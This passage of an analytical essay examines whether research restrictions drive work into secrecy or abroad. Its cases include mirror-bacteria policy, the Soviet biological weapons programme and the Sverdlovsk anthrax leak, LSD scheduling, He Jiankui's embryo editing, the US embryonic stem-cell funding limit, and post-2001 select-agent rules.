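The signatories of the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria know of nobody actively trying to create them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some supporters of that appeal argue in a Think Global Health article that self-restraint is not enough, because a determined individual would be hard to stop once the technology existed.

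Displacement matters differently for mirror bacteria, because a single laboratory that created a robust one could cause most of the harm that a ban was meant to prevent. The recombinant DNA moratorium would still have reduced the risk in proportion to the work it stopped, even if some work had continued. A ban on mirror bacteria in one country therefore achieves little unless others follow, which is why the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards stronger government action. Several of the 2024 signatories work in China, as Zhu does, so the disagreement does not follow national lines.

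The United States has gone furthest towards a formal rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, withholds federal money from some research abroad and from work that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or resist treatment. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) reports that a footnote adds creating mirror organisms. In August, Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

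Research that might produce a prohibited result, but is not certain to, can still receive federal money after an independent review, according to Clemson University. Work on a mirror ribosome could fall into that category, depending on how agencies interpret the policy. Penalties include losing federal life-science funding for up to five years, but the policy does not forbid privately funded work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that, as of September, no government had outlawed creating mirror life, and the US administration's plan to manage the risks of private research still needed congressional approval.

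## Work that continued out of sight: biological weapons, psychedelic drugs and edited embryos

A single hidden laboratory could defeat a ban on mirror bacteria, so it matters how often bans lead people to hide their work. Critics of restrictions often treat such secrecy as almost certain, and several well-known cases seem to support their view. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret after signing a treaty against them. People kept taking psychedelic drugs after governments outlawed them. A Chinese scientist concealed an experiment that led to the birth of genetically edited babies.

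But secrecy after a ban doesn't show that the ban caused it, because the people involved may already have been working in secret. It also matters how much of the work continued (s in the earlier ledger) and whether hiding it made it riskier (r).

### A treaty without inspection

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. This led to the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, which prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the wording that the Americans and Soviets negotiated left out both (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The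 treaty therefore restricted what a state could do with research more than the research itself.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own weapons programme. Part of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Together, Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

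The programme had begun in 1928, so the treaty cannot have caused it, and probably didn't cause the secrecy either, since states seldom disclose such weapons. The treaty may have changed how the programme was hidden. Once the Soviet Union had promised to have no biological weapons, a civilian organisation gave better cover than an army laboratory, and officials had to lie to other governments where they might once have kept quiet.

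The reasons Soviet leaders expanded the programme are less clear. The treaty could have made cheating more attractive, because a weapon is worth more when rivals have given up theirs, but that is speculation. American deception is another possible reason. After November 1969, a double agent passed the Soviets false messages that the United States was continuing a covert programme, and American officials did not end the operation until mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the programme, concluded that the messages had not affected the decision.

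Openness in the United States did help the Soviet programme. Its scientists learned from two books by a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and they apparently copied technical details that the US Defense Department had carelessly published in 1962 and 1972. This is evidence in favour of limits on publication.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Independent scientists could not investigate until 1992, and local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) instead draws on gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a government list used to compensate relatives.

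Meselson and colleagues found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, with a military microbiology facility at its northern end. The zone ran parallel to the wind on 2 April, two days before the first recorded illness, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. They concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the facility.

The secrecy probably made the response worse. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the escape, and vaccination began in the middle of the month. Newspapers and posters warned residents about uninspected meat. If the facility had reported the escape at once, doctors could have given antibiotics to people in the affected area before they fell ill. The number of lives this would have saved is uncertain, and the staff may not have noticed the escape immediately. Officials at the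 facility later said they knew of no escape.

The convention gave Soviet leaders another reason to lie about the accident, because the true cause pointed to a violation, though a government might have hidden such an accident even without a treaty. Soviet physicians were still presenting the false account in 1988, when they brought it to the United States. Several of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time, though they wanted more evidence.

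Defectors did more than the convention to expose the programme. The director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. The convention did at least give them grounds to object, because the Soviet Union had broken its commitment under it.

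In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, The Washington Post (1992) reported. He ordered an end to offensive research that April. In September a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). He said the work had run from 1946 to March 1992. His starting date is 18 years later than Leitenberg's but still decades before the convention.

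It is hard to tell how much weapons work the convention stopped elsewhere. The United States and Britain had abandoned their programmes before it existed. Open sources suggest that in 1990, when the convention had been in force for 15 years, as many as eight countries may have had programmes, the highest number of the twentieth century. A presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) noted no public reporting of any country with a large programme, but stressed how little information was public.

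Attempts to add verification to the convention have failed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American and European aid made some verification possible by helping convert the Biopreparat laboratories to civilian work, which let outsiders see what went on inside them. But Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

### The case against Schedule I

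LSD arrived in the United States in 1949, and psychiatrists soon began using it alongside psychotherapy, particularly for alcoholism and neuroses. By the mid-1960s they had published more than 1,000 clinical papers covering about 40,000 patients. In 1970 the Controlled Substances Act put LSD in Schedule I, the strictest category, reserved for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. American research on LSD therapy had ended by 1976.

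In 2013 the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, with Leslie King and David Nichols, argued that such controls had crippled research on LSD, psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), MDMA and cannabis. They said the rules were circular, since a drug stays in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use, but its Schedule I status makes it hard for researchers to find one. They wanted governments to exempt research from the most severe restrictions, and two British scientific associations endorsed the call, according to Imperial College London.

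Their evidence mostly describes obstacles to research. Only three British hospitals, out of several thousand, had a licence to hold the most restricted drugs. Getting a licence took about a year and cost thousands of pounds. In an American trial with cancer patients, two people had to weigh a few milligrams of psilocybin every day to guard against theft. A manufacturer quoted Nutt at least £100,000 for 100 doses. Britain's Medical Research Council had agreed to pay for a trial of psilocybin for depression, but the trial could not start because nobody could supply the drug at the required quality.

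These examples show that research was expensive and slow, but not how much research was never done. Heroin allows a rough comparison between Britain and the United States. Britain put heroin in a milder category than cannabis because doctors may prescribe it, and British scientists found it easier to study than cannabis even though it is more dangerous. In the United States, where heroin is in Schedule I, scientists hardly studied it. This suggests that a drug's legal category affects research independently of how dangerous the drug is. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists also have more reason to study a drug that doctors already prescribe.

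### Rules that came before the ban

The historian Matthew Oram argues, contrary to the usual account, that LSD research collapsed more because of general rules for testing medicines than because of any campaign against LSD. *Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016) starts with a law that Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. One company had distributed thalidomide to American doctors before its approval, supposedly for research, and about 16,000 patients had taken it.

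The new law required anyone who wanted to test an unapproved drug on people to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) details of its chemistry, its manufacture and earlier safety research. Sandoz, the manufacturer of LSD, owned much of this information for the drug. The company chose to sponsor only hospital research backed by certain government agencies.

Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951, did not qualify. He tried to sponsor his own research, but Sandoz refused to give him its data. The FDA had the data on file but could not consult it for his application without the company's permission, so it terminated the application in 1965. A Californian foundation failed in the same way, and the FDA also objected that three of the foundation's proposed investigators lacked medical qualifications.

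The number of researchers Sandoz did sponsor rose from 17 in 1963 to about 70 by 1966. These figures leave out people like Abramson, so they overstate how well the field was doing, but they don't suggest that the government was set on ending it. In April 1966 Sandoz withdrew its sponsorship. The FDA and two other federal agencies arranged for 12 investigators to keep their supplies while they applied for their own permission, and the National Institute of Mental Health took over the remaining stock.

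The sharpest fall therefore followed a company's decision. The government may still have contributed, because Sandoz cited the growing misuse of LSD and the publicity around it, and the first federal law aimed at such misuse had taken effect two months earlier. But the company's patent had also expired, and in late 1965 it was already planning to withdraw.

The 1962 law also required drug makers to prove in controlled trials that a medicine worked. *Efficacy and Enlightenment*, an earlier article by Oram, argues that difficulties with research did as much as public controversy to end LSD therapy. Therapists used the drug to change what happened in psychotherapy, so it was hard to test in the same way as an ordinary pill. Trials in the late 1960s and early 1970s gave negative or underwhelming results, and many funders concluded that the treatment did not work.

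Nutt and his colleagues draw a different lesson from the early trials. They cite a later analysis that pooled six of them and found LSD at least as effective against alcoholism as any other available treatment. Both accounts could be right, since small trials can each miss a benefit that pooling them reveals. If so, funders gave up too soon, and the later obstacles to better trials harmed patients more than anyone realised.

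The wording of the 1970 act supports Oram. The Attorney General had to register any researcher health officials recommended, unless the applicant had lied on the form, had a drug conviction or had lost a medical licence. The National Institute of Mental Health kept funding psychedelic research until 1974. FDA officials said they received few applications. In a 1972 survey of magazine readers interested in psychedelics, 81% called government red tape a large obstacle, but some of them had probably never applied.

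Schedule I therefore explains little of the original collapse, but it better explains why the field took so long to recover. By 2013 there had been only a handful of new clinical studies. In one, a small trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder, about 80% of treated patients improved, compared with 20% on a placebo. Results like that would normally attract larger trials quickly. Nobody has estimated how many studies the controls prevented, and counting published papers would not separate the effect of the controls from the loss of interest that Oram describes.

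### Hidden use without hidden research

There is little sign that LSD researchers continued their work in secret. The FDA suspected Abramson of treating patients without permission and sent an inspector in 1964, who was satisfied that Abramson had stopped. Abramson said he feared malpractice suits. The agency also sent an undercover agent to the Californian foundation, but the agent could not get a firm promise of treatment. Researchers had good reasons to stop, because most depended on hospitals, funders and journals that would not accept unapproved work.

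Drug use did continue out of sight, though it had spread widely before the bans. Nutt and his colleagues describe people who treated themselves, some taking magic mushrooms for obsessive-compulsive disorder and others taking mushrooms or LSD for extremely painful cluster headaches. They had no medical supervision and could not be sure what they were taking, whereas supervised LSD therapy had an excellent safety record.

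Prohibition may also have encouraged more dangerous substitutes. Nutt and his colleagues think that laws against cannabis probably drove the spread of synthetic versions, which are often stronger and whose toxicity is unknown. This supports the claim that a ban can make hidden activity riskier, but the activity in this case was drug use, not research. Self-treatment exposed society to much of the risk while producing almost none of the knowledge that the missing trials would have provided.

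### He Jiankui's experiment

The ban seems to have caused the concealment most directly in the case of He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he said that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV, according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*. His work led to three births. CGTN's *Chinese researcher gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene editing* (2019) reported that a court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). A colleague, Zhang Renli, received two years, according to The News International's *Beijing jails scientist who gene-edited babies*.

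The court convicted He and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, a charge not specific to embryo editing. It found that they had knowingly broken China's regulations, Chemistry World reported. They had also forged ethics documents to recruit couples in which the man had HIV, according to the press reports collected in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, which suggests that they did not expect to get ethics approval.

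Avoiding review also made the experiment more dangerous. Independent reviewers could have asked whether the technique was safe enough, whether the parents understood the risks and whether the children needed editing at all. But without any rules, He Jiankui could have done the same experiment openly, and other clinics could have copied him. Three births are few for a method that many laboratories could attempt, which suggests that rules and professional disapproval deterred most people. The count would not include anyone who edited embryos and never spoke about it.

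He Jiankui's work did not stay hidden for long, because he announced the births himself. The court said that he hoped to profit from the technology. A scientist who wants credit or customers has to reveal the work eventually, whereas a weapons programme can stay secret for decades and still serve its purpose.

### Companies in search of permissive countries

In the United States, edited embryos may not be used to create babies, but no federal statute forbids editing an embryo in a laboratory, as the law professor Henry Greely noted in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Most states also allow such research, and the FDA has authority only once someone plans to put an edited embryo into a woman.

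As a result, much of the early work can happen in the open. The New York company Origin Genomics showed reporters its frozen embryos and experiments for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Couples from families with severe genetic disorders donated the embryos, and Origin's scientists extract stem cells from them to test whether the company's tools can correct the mutations safely. The company asked NPR not to reveal the laboratory's address for security reasons. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, argues that it may be time to reconsider the ban on using edited embryos to have children.

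Other companies have looked abroad. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, which permits such research, according to Business Standard (2025). Its investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bootstrap Bio was reportedly considering trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 (Center for Genetics and Society, *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). These moves would shift the work across borders, as happened with the stem-cell scientists, and the work would not need to be secret.

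Preventive has kept some of its plans quiet. Its executives said privately that they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established that embryo editing is safe. The American ban may explain some of this discretion, but a start-up with a controversial product and wealthy investors has other reasons to avoid attention.

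Moving abroad has proved harder than planned. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Manhattan Genomics, which Tie had co-founded before Origin, broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ifeng's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, citing Tie, dates Manhattan's closure to March 2026, but according to the Financial Times report, she founded Origin that month, after Manhattan had been inactive for several months.

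So far, the ban has not stopped companies from editing embryos in American laboratories, but it was never meant to. The companies' plans for pregnancies abroad show that they want to avoid the ban, though it is not yet clear whether they can. If one succeeds, the added danger will depend on what the host country requires, such as independent review of the safety evidence before a trial and medical follow-up of the children.

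## The United States funding limit on embryonic stem cells

American scientists who worked with embryonic stem cells between 2001 and 2009 faced a milder limit than the companies that now want to edit embryos. They could legally do almost any experiment, but the federal government would fund only some. Because they didn't need to hide their work, they moved it openly to other funders and other countries, and their published papers show where it went.

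### What the policy forbade and allowed

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, which is why many people object to the research. Once removed, the cells can multiply in a laboratory for years, forming what biologists call a line, so one embryo can supply many research groups.

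Since 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to its annual health spending law, barring federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson had relied instead on money from the biotechnology company Geron. According to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, the health department's chief lawyer under President Clinton read the amendment narrowly, to mean that the government could not pay to destroy an embryo but could pay for research on a stem cell line that someone else had already made. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited grant applications in August 2000, but George W. Bush then won the presidency and his administration put the applications on hold.

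Bush announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. It allowed federal grants for research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not on lines made later. More than sixty lines initially qualified. The policy applied only to federal grants, so research with private, state or local money stayed legal. The Dickey Amendment also governs only federal spending, and Congress had never outlawed the research itself.

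The Clinton administration left office without awarding any grants, so the Bush administration was the first to fund this research. Many scientists still saw the policy as a restriction because they had expected to use new lines too. The cut-off date mattered because mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, so those lines were a poor basis for treatments. A scientist with a federal grant could work on newer lines only in a physically separate laboratory funded with other money.

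President Obama ended the policy by executive order in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first additional lines that December. The Dickey Amendment remains in force, so federal money still cannot pay for making a line.

### The early loss of follow-on research

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much follow-on research American scientists would have produced without the policy. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a 2001 NIH report, counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007, and classed each citing paper as American or foreign by its corresponding author's address.

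Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that the policy did not restrict. RNA interference was also a breakthrough of 1998, Americans had pioneered it, and scientists could not easily switch between the two fields. The researchers used difference-in-differences with an extra comparison to test whether American citations fell further behind foreign ones in stem cells than in RNA interference.

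The table gives the estimated change in American output, using RNA interference and two alternative comparison groups.

| Period | RNA interference | Neighbouring papers in the same journals | Other stem-cell papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28% (could be chance) |
| 2002–03 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–07 | −29% | −23% | +5% (could be chance) |

Furman and colleagues estimate that American output fell 35 to 40% below expectation, with the loss concentrated in 2001–2003. In 2003, the worst year, output was about 40% of the level implied by the comparison with RNA interference. By 2007 the remaining gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

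The fall in 2001 is hard to blame on the policy. The researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so few papers from 2001 could reflect an announcement made that August. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists, but the election result was not clear until December 2000, and nobody yet had a federal grant for this research to lose. The year-by-year estimates also show a dip of more than a third in 1999, although it was not statistically significant by the usual standard and had mostly gone by 2000.

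The fall in 2002 and 2003 is better evidence because it appears against all three comparison groups, but its size is less certain. Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem-cell papers because scientists could easily switch from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. Such switching would have made the loss look larger, as in the earlier invented example, yet this comparison gives the smallest loss. One possible reason is that American stem-cell research as a whole lagged behind research on RNA interference. The policy could have caused that lag by discouraging laboratories that used several kinds of stem cell, or something else could have caused it.

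Counting citations to 16 papers also misses research that started from an entirely new method. If Americans responded to the policy by inventing ways to make stem cells that didn't build on the core papers, the estimate would count their work as lost.

### Private money and foreign partners

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities produced about a third less than expected on average, and those at other institutions produced 46% less. After 2003, the leading universities recovered almost fully, but the others recovered only partly.

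Access to private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and it had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The institute kept its work on embryonic cells strictly apart from federally funded research, and several faculty members ran separate laboratories for it. Raising the money and building the laboratories took a few years, which fits the timing of the recovery. A smaller university that depended on federal grants could not do the same.

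Companies also paid for some of the work. Geron continued to fund Thomson, and its own scientists were among the most active Americans building on the core papers. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline later gave the Harvard institute a five-year grant of $25 million. Private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001, though Furman and colleagues could not find precise totals. In 2005, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells, out of about $550 million for stem cells of all kinds.

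The number of American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but showed no loss after that. The number by Americans alone fell much further. A partner abroad could work on new stem cell lines with government support while the American laboratory did a part of the project that its own grants allowed.

Planning was difficult even for scientists with private money. The rules changed with the presidency in 2001 and again in 2009, and further political and legal disputes followed Obama's order. Furman and colleagues could not separate the effects of this uncertainty from those of the policy itself. If uncertainty did much of the damage, a clear and stable limit might do less damage than the American one, even if it restricted the same research.

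Dominique McMahon interviewed people in the field in China, India and Brazil. In all three countries, some said that American reluctance over embryonic stem cells gave them a real chance to make a difference.

### Why a later count found no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They counted papers about human embryonic stem cells instead of papers that cited earlier work, and found 1,847 from 1999 to 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference. A paper with authors in several countries counted for each country.

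They also classified countries as flexible or constrained, based on their policies on embryonic stem cells. The table shows shares for the same years in every field except RNA interference, where the count starts in 1998.

| Authors based in | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
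| 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Counting from 1980, the American share of other stem-cell papers was 31%. Whichever figure one uses, Americans did at least as well in embryonic stem cells as in the fields the policy did not restrict. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, though they acknowledge a lag in the early 2000s.

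Both findings can be right, mainly because of when the papers appeared. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells came out in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the total. Even if Americans would have written twice as many of those without the policy, their share for the whole period would have risen by less than one percentage point. Furman and colleagues could detect an early loss because they counted every paper that cited the core work, whatever its subject. Americans had published 442 such papers by the end of 2001.

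A country's share of papers can also hide a loss when other countries are doing worse. Scientists in the constrained countries published far fewer papers on embryonic stem cells than their strength in related fields would suggest, which left a larger share for everyone else. The Americans and the flexible countries together wrote 88% of the papers. If they had split that 88% in the same proportions as in RNA interference, the American share would have been about 42%, or about 35% with the proportions from other stem-cell research.

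The actual share of 34% was therefore about a fifth below what one comparison implied and almost exactly what the other implied. Furman and colleagues' estimates for 2004–07 are similar, with a continuing loss relative to RNA interference and none relative to other stem cells. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which field better indicates what Americans would have done without the limit.

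This calculation cannot show that the policy caused the shortfall. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for embryonic stem-cell research in the hope of gaining an advantage, so they might have taken a larger share even without Bush's funding limit. But the field began in Wisconsin, and that early lead might have given Americans more than their usual share. The evidence is fairly good for a loss of two or three years but weak for a lasting one.

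### Countries whose limits covered all money

The shortfall in embryonic stem cell research was much larger in the constrained countries than in the United States. Their scientists wrote 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% on other stem cells and 25% on RNA interference. Germany's share was 4%, compared with 8% and 7% in the other fields, and Japan's was 4%, compared with 9% and 10%. Scientists in these countries remained productive in general and kept publishing on other stem cells, which most of the constrained countries allowed.

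Germany is an especially useful comparison because its law, like the American policy, allowed research on existing lines, but prohibited scientists from making new ones regardless of who paid. A German university therefore could not use private money to make new lines, as Harvard did. Germany's share roughly halved while the American share held up, which suggests that private and state money made much of the difference. The comparison does not prove this, because public attitudes to embryo research also differed between the two countries, and Germany had no early lead to build on.

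Classifying the countries involved some judgement. Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained, whereas Furman and colleagues list it among the more permissive countries. Leaving Japan out reduces the constrained countries' shares to about 7% of papers on embryonic stem cells, 19% on other stem cells and 15% on RNA interference. The gap is just as wide, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Japan.

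### Where the research moved

Within the United States, embryonic stem-cell research became concentrated in states that funded it. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began doing so in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008. The states provided about $250 million in 2007. From about that year, the number of papers rose sharply in the states that had started early and fell in those that never funded the research. California eventually accounted for 30% of American papers and Massachusetts for 12%.

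State money came too late to explain the start of the recovery. New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so in December 2005, but American output had begun to rebound in 2004. The states that funded the research also already tended to be strong in biology, so some of their later lead would probably have appeared without the grants.

Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, Americans in this field worked with partners in countries with flexible policies on the research 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times for other stem cells and RNA interference. International collaboration was growing in every field, but this difference suggests that scientists chose partners partly because of the rules in the partners' countries.

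The policy was most likely to affect derivation, the making of new stem-cell lines. The Dickey Amendment had already barred federal money for derivation itself. Bush's policy also withheld federal money from research on any new line, so an American who made one had fewer colleagues who could easily use it. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) examined derivation separately from other embryonic stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues report that the study found American performance in derivation fell by about 6% relative to American performance in the field as a whole.

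Scientists in countries with flexible stem cell policies gained the share of derivation research that Americans lost. Between 2002 and 2005, their share of derivation research was 17.8% higher than their share of the whole field. Americans also collaborated with scientists abroad more in derivation than in other parts of the field. Vakili and colleagues point out that derivation accounted for less than a tenth of the papers, so a loss there hardly affected the total. However, counting papers may understate the importance of derivation, because other scientists need the cell lines it produces.

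By the middle of the decade, the share of the work that continued elsewhere (s in the earlier ledger) was therefore high. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an embryo would object just as much if it happened in Singapore or in a donor-funded laboratory as in a federally funded one. For that person, the relative harm of the displaced work (r) is about 1, so the policy prevented little of the harm they care about.

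Many opponents also had the narrower aim of keeping taxpayers from supporting the destruction of embryos. Kheriaty and the law professor Carter Snead argued to the NIH that public money should instead go to stem-cell research that they consider ethically acceptable. Bush's policy largely achieved this aim, even if the research moved elsewhere, because federal grants gave nobody a reason to destroy another embryo. People can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the policy worked, depending on whether they judge it by the number of embryos saved or by what taxpayers supported.

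### New limits in 2026

Federal policy has since tightened again, beginning with fetal tissue, a different material from embryonic stem cells. On 22 January 2026 the NIH (2026) stopped funding research that uses tissue from elective abortions. UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy* says that tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths is still allowed. The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reported that scientists may also keep using cell lines made from fetal cells years ago. The next day HHS (2026), the NIH's parent department, announced the same limit for all research it funds. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article from an anti-abortion news site, reports that the Department of War adopted a similar rule in October.

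Limits on fetal-tissue research have also changed with the presidency. The first Trump administration ended such research inside the NIH in June 2019 and made outside grants harder to get. President Biden reversed those rules in April 2021. In September 2025 the NIH decided not to renew 17 projects, including work on HIV and several cancers, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*.

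Officials justified the new rule partly by the decline in fetal tissue use since 2019. NIH spending on it fell from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in fiscal 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). But the first restrictions also began in 2019 and may have caused part of the decline. If so, the reasoning is circular, a problem Nutt and his colleagues also saw in drug law. Spending was still low three years after Biden lifted the restrictions. This could be because substitutes had improved or because laboratories had left the field and did not return, and the spending totals aren't enough to tell which. The International Society for Stem Cell Research argues that alternatives such as organoids, small tissue models grown from cells, often complement fetal tissue without replacing it.

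The NIH has so far taken a milder measure on embryonic stem cells. On 23 January, the NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new lines for its registry, which lists the lines that federally funded scientists may use. These scientists can still use the 503 lines already approved. Officials said they were receiving fewer applications and had last approved a line in December 2023. They also noted that scientists increasingly use induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic ones.

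The NIH's director called the pause temporary, and the agency took public comments until 24 April. In *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026), FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked the agency to resume approvals.

The pause resembles Bush's policy, since both allow old lines and exclude new ones, but it will probably do less harm to research if it goes no further. Scientists now have about eight times as many approved lines, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases, and they have an alternative that did not exist in 2001. A limit on the approved lines would be more disruptive because it would stop projects already under way, whereas Bush's policy interrupted no federally funded work on embryonic stem cells because there was none. The NIH may be considering such a limit, since it has asked which research could replace embryonic cells altogether.

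## Security rules for dangerous pathogens after 2001

After 2001, the American government funded far more research on anthrax, plague and Ebola than before, but made it a crime for most people to keep these pathogens. This was almost the reverse of the stem-cell policy, which withheld federal money but left the research lawful. The funding and the rules came within months of each other, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

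### From mail-order plague to the select agent list

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes. No law prohibited the purchase, but the supplier required customers to run a laboratory, so Harris faked a letterhead and gave his home address. When he telephoned to complain that the parcel was late, the experiments he described made staff suspicious. They alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and police found the vials unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

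The story comes from Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response. Congress adopted the committee's framework in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The act required the health department to list the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, now known as select agents, and to control their transfer while keeping them available for research and teaching. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of the 42 listed agents had to register with the CDC, but laboratories that only kept existing stocks did not.

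That gap mattered in autumn 2001, when anthrax spores sent through the American mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that had no peaceful justification. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and users of illegal drugs. In 2002 the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act extended registration to everyone who possessed or used a select agent, introduced background checks and inspections, and brought diseases of livestock and crops under the rules.

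Prosecutors soon used the new law against a University of Connecticut student. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he had kept frozen anthrax-infected tissue after his professor told him to clear out old specimens. His supervisors explained that graduate students learn to save such material, but prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession of a select agent.

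A registered laboratory must record its stocks, train its staff, write security and emergency plans, and admit federal inspectors. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and since 2012 each approval has lasted three years. The 2012 rules also created a stricter category, Tier 1, for 13 agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these agents need three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and they must continually assess their staff. By 2012 the FBI had named Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army laboratory for 30 years, as the sender of the anthrax letters, so officials wanted protection against insiders as well as people like Harris.

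### Casadevall and Relman's worry

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that such rules could make society more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics by hindering research on vaccines and treatments. The worry is plausible because researchers developing these defenses need to work with the dangerous pathogens themselves. Those developing an anthrax vaccine, for example, eventually have to test it against live anthrax, so they must follow every rule meant to keep anthrax from attackers.

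Casadevall and Relman accepted that the rules help when an attacker has no other source of a pathogen. Smallpox, for example, no longer circulates, and Ebola was long considered hard to obtain from nature. But many select agents occur naturally in the United States, where someone with some microbiological training could isolate them. For these agents, securing laboratory stocks may give a false sense of security. Casadevall and Relman also objected that the original rules treated all listed agents alike. The Tier 1 category partly addressed this objection.

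### Anthrax and Ebola research after the laws

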